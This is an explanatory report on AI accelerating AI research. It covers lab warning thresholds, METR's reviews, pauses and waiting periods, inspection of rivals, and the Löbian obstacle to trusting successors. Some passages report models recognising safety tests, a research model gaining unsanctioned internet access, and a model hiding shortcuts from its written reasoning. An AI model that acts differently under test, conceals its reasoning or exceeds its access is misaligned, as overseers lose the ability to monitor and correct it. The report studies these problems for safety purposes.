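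Several of the ten cases involved a threshold. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful. Nuclear weapons depend on a chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material. For the Atlantic crossing record, the threshold was range. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

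The aeroplane is a good analogy for the last human tasks in AI research, because steady progress on one measure produced a jump in another. Grace argues that people could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and a missile has to travel very fast to cross an ocean unpowered, so the first crossing was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. People can sometimes predict an abrupt change by measuring what leads up to it.

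The study found fewer jumps in measures of overall performance than in single features such as the size of a ship. This is some evidence against a jump in something as broad as research ability. But in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. So further progress is more likely to be fast after a jump.

### How suddenly the last two big methods arrived

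A hundred years of progress in one step is a very demanding standard for AI, where systems can go from struggling with a task to doing it well in two years. The arrival of the transformer is a more useful comparison. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

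Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and measured how much computing power each needed to reach the same error. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an error level that small models can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. They then extrapolated along the trend in computing power for notable models, and estimated a factor of about 77 at the 2017 level and, for an early form of transformer, 352 at the 2023 level.

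Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the whole gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of the gain came from the transformer and 16 per cent from the Chinchilla result on balancing model size and data. Most of the other changes they tested contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each. They conclude that progress in methods has been "more punctuated than smooth". However, their largest model had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. An earlier estimate of the total gain was a factor of 22,000.

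The discovery was sudden, but the benefit grew over several years as developers bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth. The AI Impacts study requires ten years of progress for even a moderate jump, so this gain would not qualify.

If researchers had not discovered the transformer until 2023, developers would already have had the chips to use it at that year's scale. On these estimates, the immediate gain would have been about 352-fold, equal to roughly four years of growth in computing power. So the chips now in data centres could make the gains from the next such discovery more abrupt than those from the last. The discovery might also be hard to recognise, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can look ordinary in small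 experiments.

Reasoning models, the latest big change in method, had a smaller immediate effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found that on three science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models did about as well as an ordinary model would with ten times the training compute. Training compute takes about 20 months to grow that much. Progress also sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

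Neither change gave developers a superintelligence overnight. But if a company plans its safety work around the existing trend, a jump worth 20 months can remove most of the time it expected to have, even if the jump is too small to stand out in a history of technology.

Experts disagree about what this history implies for the next new method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that the efficiency of the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from gains due to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to fitting software to particular chips. For example, a hobbyist can now match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms,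 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from better data.

Byrnes takes this as modest support for sudden change. If researchers nearly reach a method's limit soon after they start using it, a new method could go from useless to very powerful with little extra work. But the evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. If big gains come from rare new designs and need ever more computing power, AI systems good at small refinements may not speed up progress for long. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise says that methods whose benefit grows with scale can be part of a plausible argument for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion.

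### The case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, is the best-known defender of gradual change. *Foom & Doom 1* presents his argument and responds to it. He argues that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier, because many people are already looking for them. AI's advantages over people, such as speed and easy copying, are available before it reaches human level. Developers can use them to make up for a system's weaknesses, so flawed systems become useful early and change the world before better ones arrive. In an often-quoted version of this forecast, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

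Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but argues that a gradual rise needs some bottleneck that developers can remove only slowly. He can't see what that bottleneck would be for a brain-like system. Computing power is an obvious candidate for today's language models. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for continued progress with language models than for a new method that needs hardly any chips.

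So far, language models have largely developed as Christiano would expect. Companies used weak coding assistants, then better ones, and these measurably affected research long before full automation. Anthropic likewise sees most progress as incremental. It considers whether the abilities it measures might stop improving, perhaps because more data and computing power can't produce a great researcher's judgement, but thinks this unlikely because none has levelled off yet.

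But gradual change can be fast, and AI systems are learning to do the incremental work that produces it. The pace could double several times without any one month looking unusual.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

If change is gradual, specialists should see it coming, but some appear to have underestimated the acceleration in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected such a large acceleration either.

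The miss is less certain than it looks from those numbers, because a factor of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, wouldn't have surprised most of METR's team. METR attributed a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI. Removing that fifth still leaves a factor of about 1.8, so if the central estimate is right, AI contributed several times as much as Greenblatt had expected.

Other forecasts had already needed correcting. Ajeya Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. With ten months of the year left, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions for software engineering felt "much too conservative". Before METR published its estimate, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under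 30.

Forecasters can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this forecast. The deadline hasn't quite passed, but in 2026 Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, which would be odd in a system that could rival Nobel laureates in most fields.

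These cases show that forecasts can be far off over a single year, even without a new learning method, but they are too few to show that forecasters usually expect change too late. Outsiders also learn about such changes late. METR published its estimate about a year after the faster pace began. Other signs appeared in between, including an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz says came out about six weeks before METR's report. But most of the evidence was inside the company, so outsiders had only fragments while the change was under way.

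### Danger without a complete loop

Even if full recursive self-improvement were a long way off, AI might pose serious risks sooner, because a system can be dangerous without being able to build its successor. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck in defence has moved from finding such flaws to repairing them. An attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws and exploit any that had not been repaired. People built Mythos Preview with a great deal of help from AI, but the danger would be the same if they had used none.

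The original inference is weak because the absence of the complete loop is poor evidence that it won't come soon, and because its continued absence wouldn't keep AI safe. We can't estimate from either point how likely the loop is to come soon. A new method could change everything, but that was just as true in 1965, when Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines, and anyone who had thought this likely in every year since would have been wrong each time.

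Anyone who says the risk is high therefore has to explain which mechanism they expect and why it is likely. The evidence for Byrnes's new learning method is mostly an analogy with the brain and a view about how simple its design must be. He guesses that AGI will probably take 5 to 25 years, but adds that nobody really knows. The evidence for the automation of the remaining human tasks includes measurements of the share of work that AI does, its success rate on open-ended problems and the pace at which models improve. These measurements have risen quickly, and they are a much better reason for concern in 2026 than the mere possibility of a surprise.

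## Setting warning thresholds and being able to slow down

If a new measurement in April 2027 shows that Anthropic's pace has doubled again, someone will have to decide whether to slow down. That decision gets harder once a model is ready for use and competitors are close behind. A warning threshold lets a developer decide beforehand.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes a general procedure in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would be too risky without enough safeguards, and tie their tests to decisions about development and release. For AI research automation, a developer has to choose a measure, set a threshold, name the action that follows and let someone independent check the result. For example, a company could promise to postpone its next training run if outside evaluators find that its models' scores are rising at least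 twice as fast per year as in an earlier period. Without a named action, the company can cross the threshold and carry on as before, and if it does the measuring itself, it has a financial reason to find that the threshold hasn't been reached.

### Three companies' thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, is dated 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for AI research is met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause is plausibly AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

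OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose. The table compares Anthropic's threshold with the thresholds in the 2025 versions of these frameworks.

| Framework | What the developer measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Pace of progress | Twice the earlier rate |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Help to researchers | As if every researcher had a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
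| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Pace of progress, or ability | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or an agent better than human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Pace of progress | Substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | Ability | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

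A company that improves its models twice as fast as before meets the first of Anthropic's conditions but is well below OpenAI's fivefold level. It may also meet Google DeepMind's condition, depending on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's lower level is based on how much help researchers get, so a company could reach it well before its models improved any faster.

Anthropic's condition about the cause is useful because a threshold on pace alone can give a false alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in 2024. That would nearly have triggered a false alarm, since AI was doing very little of the research at the time.

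The frameworks also differ in what a company must do. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The consequence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was milder. If the company became less confident that its model couldn't automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive, which would give outsiders more information but wouldn't slow development.

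### What a staff survey could rule out

That February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

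METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 didn't choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then chose it, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. Still, following up only on the alarming answers tends to reduce their number.

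METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. For later surveys, METR recommended a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. It also suggested tracking how efficient training methods had become and how much the company spent on research, since these might give earlier warning than asking staff what a model could do.

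METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research rather than a large speed-up in progress. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, even if people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic's current threshold covers this case because it concerns the pace of progress.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

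The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report both put the speed-up below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it didn't rule out a higher figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review of that report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low and the company has time to prepare.

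In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its estimate of a roughly doubled pace, and the next day Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, according to Zinner, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

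METR's main estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors in that estimate roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is two or more.

A threshold therefore also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose two companies both set their threshold at a doubling, and the interval always has the same proportions as METR's. A company that acts as soon as the interval includes two would act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waits until the whole interval is above two would act only at about 2.5.

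The condition about the cause is also open to dispute. METR estimates that AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so Anthropic fell slightly short of the threshold if AI has to cause the whole doubling. If AI only has to be the main cause, METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic crossed it, but Tadepalli's calculation doesn't.

The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company can declare a crossing before the measured pace reaches two. That is sensible for a warning, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's forecasts are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

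### Capability scores and prediction error

A threshold on pace is only as good as the measure of progress behind it. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, explains that the index relies on item response theory, a method for putting tests of different difficulty on one scale. In a common form of the theory,

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

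C is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and s sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. Because models and tasks are on the same scale, researchers can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. With s equal to 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty solves half the tasks, and a gain of one unit raises that to 73 per cent. If its ability is already three units above the difficulty, the same gain raises its score from 95 to 98 per cent, which a 100-question test can hardly detect. Developers then need harder tests, which are difficult to build. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting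 harder to measure.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which doesn't rely on a limited set of test questions. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, and its logarithm is the loss used in scaling laws.

OpenAI measures loss after pre-training, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open mathematical problems. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached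 a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a fixed amount of computing power will be equivalent to nine times as much after two years. Better methods also lower the loss, so a limit on loss would account for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who made this argument but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Cotra also welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and hoped that other companies would follow.

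Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss is blind to reinforcement learning, which comes later and has produced much of the recent progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give scores that illustrate the problem:

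| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built in that time. Loss has fallen sharply since then, so such a limit would have had more effect in 2026.

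The second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by moving some of its best training text from pre-training to a later stage, after the loss is measured. The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

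Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace. The effect might be smaller, because the developers in Ivanov's data could also work on improving pre-training, and under a limit they would shift that effort to the later stages of training.

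Companies can't yet compare their models' losses either, because each tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. A common test would need text that no company had trained on, so an outside body would have to keep it secret and run the tests. Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring recursive self-improvement, but METR needed eleven weeks of access and considerable judgement to estimate it.

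### Halts, waits and delays

A company that has crossed a threshold also needs a way to stop. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, a thousand agents that each take one action a second could take up to 35,000 more actions. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

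A halt like that deals with a system that is misbehaving now. Slowing the self-improvement loop is a different task, because progress comes from thousands of ordinary jobs, none of which is at fault. To slow the loop, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable.

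*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the six-week pause "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

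The two figures differ so much because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and their agents can keep testing better training methods, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have trained in November. But Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the company gets six weeks for that before the run begins. The delay would be worth much more than three days if Anthropic used the time to fix a serious weakness.

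The 14-day wait would slow the loop more, although it sounds like a smaller measure, because it delays the step in which a new model helps build the next. Lifland's team estimates that observing the wait throughout the period of rapid automation would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays add up because each new model reaches researchers late, so work on its successor also starts late.

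Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to go further and require a wait before a significantly more capable model may help improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. His aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks AI may soon be capable of and considers dangerous for any company to attempt. Lifland's team estimates that this wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The wait would also impose a minimum time for each generation of models, which keeps growth finite in the simple growth model.

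Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly more capable". Claude Opus 4.8 scored only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the capability index. If the law required a wait only after a gain of five points, a company could start using five such models in a row without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the full waiting period. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement and takes effect in January 2027.

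### Checking that a rival has stopped

A company will be more willing to slow down if it can confirm that its competitors are doing the same. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An inspector would have to be able to use such tools to find out how many chips a rival has, what those chips are doing and what the work is for.

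Finding the chips is probably the easiest part, because a data centre big enough for a large training run needs a lot of power and cooling. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they count on site. They would be less likely to find a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. That many chips could not train a leading model but could run many small experiments.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. In pre-training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data to keep one set of weights up to date. When chips answer customers' questions, they can work in small groups that exchange little data with each other. Inspectors could therefore look for heavy traffic between groups, or limit the connections between them to make a large training run impractical. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts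 at tasks, which is the same operation as answering a customer.

Developers could also keep records for inspectors to test. During permitted work, a computer would regularly store a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Inspectors would choose random intervals between fingerprints, repeat the computation and check that the fingerprints matched. If a company had falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had falsified 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, and repeating the computation requires access to weights and training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

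The purpose of the work is the hardest thing to check. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could use its new model for safety research but not to make future models more capable. Both kinds of work involve writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and a tool that makes experiments cheaper helps with both. An inspector would need to read people's instructions to the agents and understand why they gave them. Lifland prefers a limit on how much computing power a company may use for AI research, regardless of the model. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips.

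Even a perfectly verified pause in training wouldn't stop people from thinking about better methods or trying them at small scale. A rival could save these ideas and use them all when the pause ended. The estimate that a six-week delay gains two to three days suggests that the saved ideas could cancel much of the time gained by a pause.

Within one country, embedded evaluators could do some of this checking. These are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants the law to require them at every frontier developer. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan also includes them in his reply on perplexity, but neither of the two OpenAI essays on capability limits provides for outside checks. American and Chinese companies seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access without an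 agreement between their governments.

### Capture, competition and self-set rules

Critics call proposals like Amodei's regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which he first called for a slower pace, Amodei (2026) mentions that Anthropic already faces this accusation when it argues for regulation. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a small one.

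The details of the plan weaken the charge, though. A waiting period would fall mainly on the companies with the best models, including Anthropic, and would give those behind them time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. But a finished law might not keep those provisions.

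The fear that rivals will catch up is more serious. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, delaying the automation of AI research by two months would use up a sixth to a third of that lead, and delaying the automation of other office work by five months would use up two fifths to five sixths. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine a slower pace with chip export controls, to slow China too, and with international coordination on safety.

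Lifland accepts Amodei's description of the race but draws a different conclusion. His team thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it takes a year or two of extra work, the American lead might cover much of that time, but if it takes ten years, no unilateral delay would be long enough.

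The third objection is that companies set their own thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. Anthropic issued three versions of its policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions can correct mistakes, such as the test of ruling out full automation, which METR showed was too weak. But when a model crosses a threshold without causing visible harm, the threshold looks too strict, and the company can raise it.

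Companies can also make honest mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that the company was late to discover an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters. Outside reviewers might have found it sooner, but they currently often get information late. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have mattered less a year earlier. METR's review came out on 5 November, almost four months after that date. If each cycle of self-improvement takes about three months, an outside review of one model arrives when the next is already in use.

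Reviewers also need the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's May review, but let it appear without redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. An evaluator in that position can say that a company has probably crossed its threshold, but may not be able to publish the evidence.

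## Preparing checks for AI systems built by AI

Waiting periods and outside reviews give people time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one, but people also need to know how to examine it. Checks are hard to prepare when the method behind the model may not exist yet. Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like learning algorithm to go from its first promising results to superintelligence within two years, which would leave little time to design checks after those results appear. Developers can start with checks that would work for any method, then add others that suit their current models.

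### Checks that work for any method

The most general check is to have people who didn't build a system test what it does, using problems that played no part in its development. This works equally well for a language model and a brain-like system. Its main weakness is that a capable system may notice the test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model appeared to be 0 per cent misaligned in Anthropic's tests, meaning that it never acted against its developers' intended aims, but it had recognised that they were tests. Developers therefore also need to monitor what a system does in ordinary use.

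Limiting access to an AI system's files also helps, whatever method produced the system. A developer has to store any trained system as files, and a thief who copies them gets the system without its monitoring. Security would matter even more for a system that needs as little hardware as Byrnes expects, because a thief could easily run a copy.

Developers can also keep records of what AI changed, including which model wrote which training data, code and tests, and who approved them. Suppose evaluators find a fault in a sixth-generation model and trace it to data that the third generation wrote. Developers could use the records to find which other models trained on that data and return to the last version that didn't. Without records, they would have to suspect everything made since the third generation.

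### Checks tied to today's models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. A new kind of system might not produce such text, just as AlphaZero, for example, chose its moves without writing out any reasoning.

This check is already getting weaker for language models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

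Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which looked like better behaviour, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

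Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, could reveal what a model's text leaves out. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now uses it to look for unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't mention, and to investigate incidents. But researchers fit these tools to particular networks, and a new design could force them to start again.

### Whether this work is premature

Researchers may not be able to design good checks for a method that nobody has described. Some of the best-known theory about self-improving systems dates from 2013 and concerns agents that act only on formal proofs, which today's language models don't do. Researchers who prepare checks now may again plan for the wrong kind of system.

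The doubt hardly applies to outside tests, security and records, which are useful for current models and would remain useful if the method changed. They also take time to put in place. Suppose that protecting a company's weights from a determined thief takes three years, and that a new method appears two years before the protection is needed. A company that waits for the method before starting will be a year late. If it starts now, at worst it will spend the money earlier than necessary.

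Work on written reasoning and interpretability is more of a gamble, but a sensible one while most of the measured acceleration comes from language models. Lindsey's team has moved from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully to research that could help within 6 to 18 months. This shift makes sense if models improve quickly, but it means less work on general questions about networks, which is probably more likely to help with an unfamiliar design.

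### The successor problem

Any system that builds its successor has to pass on the aims its developers intended. Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind interviewed in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), saw this as a problem of delegation. In his view, once a successor is far more capable than people, they can't work out directly whether it is safe, so they have to leave some of that reasoning to the system that built it and need grounds for trusting that system.

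Developers could try to avoid the problem by allowing only changes they know are safe. Kumar thought that telling safe changes from unsafe ones would require understanding self-improvement so deeply that anyone who could do it could probably solve the whole problem.

A parent system also needs a reason to preserve its aims. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether an agent has such a reason depends on how it values the future. For example, an agent that aims to cure a disease might be able to rewrite that aim. If it judges each plan by whatever aim it will have later, its best plan is to adopt one that is very easy to meet. If it uses its present aim to judge plans, it will keep that aim, because rewriting it would cure nobody. Everitt and colleagues defined value in a way that makes every optimal agent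 essentially leave itself unmodified. However, such an agent would protect a mistaken aim as firmly as a good one.

### Why an agent can't prove its successor sound

An agent that wants to pass on its aims still has to find out whether its successor will pursue them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor of the same kind, which builds another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor.

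Their agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that also acts only on safety proofs in T. It knows that any action the successor takes will have been proved safe in T. To approve the successor, it also needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

People who trust T make that step without noticing. The agent can't, because it reasons inside T. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement P, a consistent system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P.

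The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P is true." Suppose T can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable.

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so. L then gives P, so T proves P.
2. T can go through that reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Since T trusts its proofs of P, it can also prove "if T proves L, then P is true".
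4. That sentence is L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can verify that it has proved L, and step 3 then gives P.

The argument works for any statement P. So if T trusted all its own proofs, it could prove that 0 = 1, and from that anything, including that every action is safe. The agent could still approve a successor by proving in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, but then it would have to do all the reasoning it was building the successor to do.

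Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty for a machine that rewrites its own code. Before the change, the machine should verify that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't verify this even for the reasoning it already uses.

### Attempts to get past Löb's theorem

A formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so each agent could give its successor slightly weaker axioms. But if the first agent had ten extra axioms and each successor had one fewer, the chain would end after ten successors. Each would also be worse at mathematics than its parent, so this approach would not produce self-improvement.

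Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever without letting the agents' reasoning fall below a chosen level. One gives the agent axioms that imply standard set theory contradicts itself, something hardly any mathematician believes. The other makes the agent's trust depend on an unknown number that falls by one with each successor. People outside the system can make this number as large as they like, but the agent can't prove it is above zero. Both solve the mathematical problem, but neither gives a real system a sensible set of beliefs.

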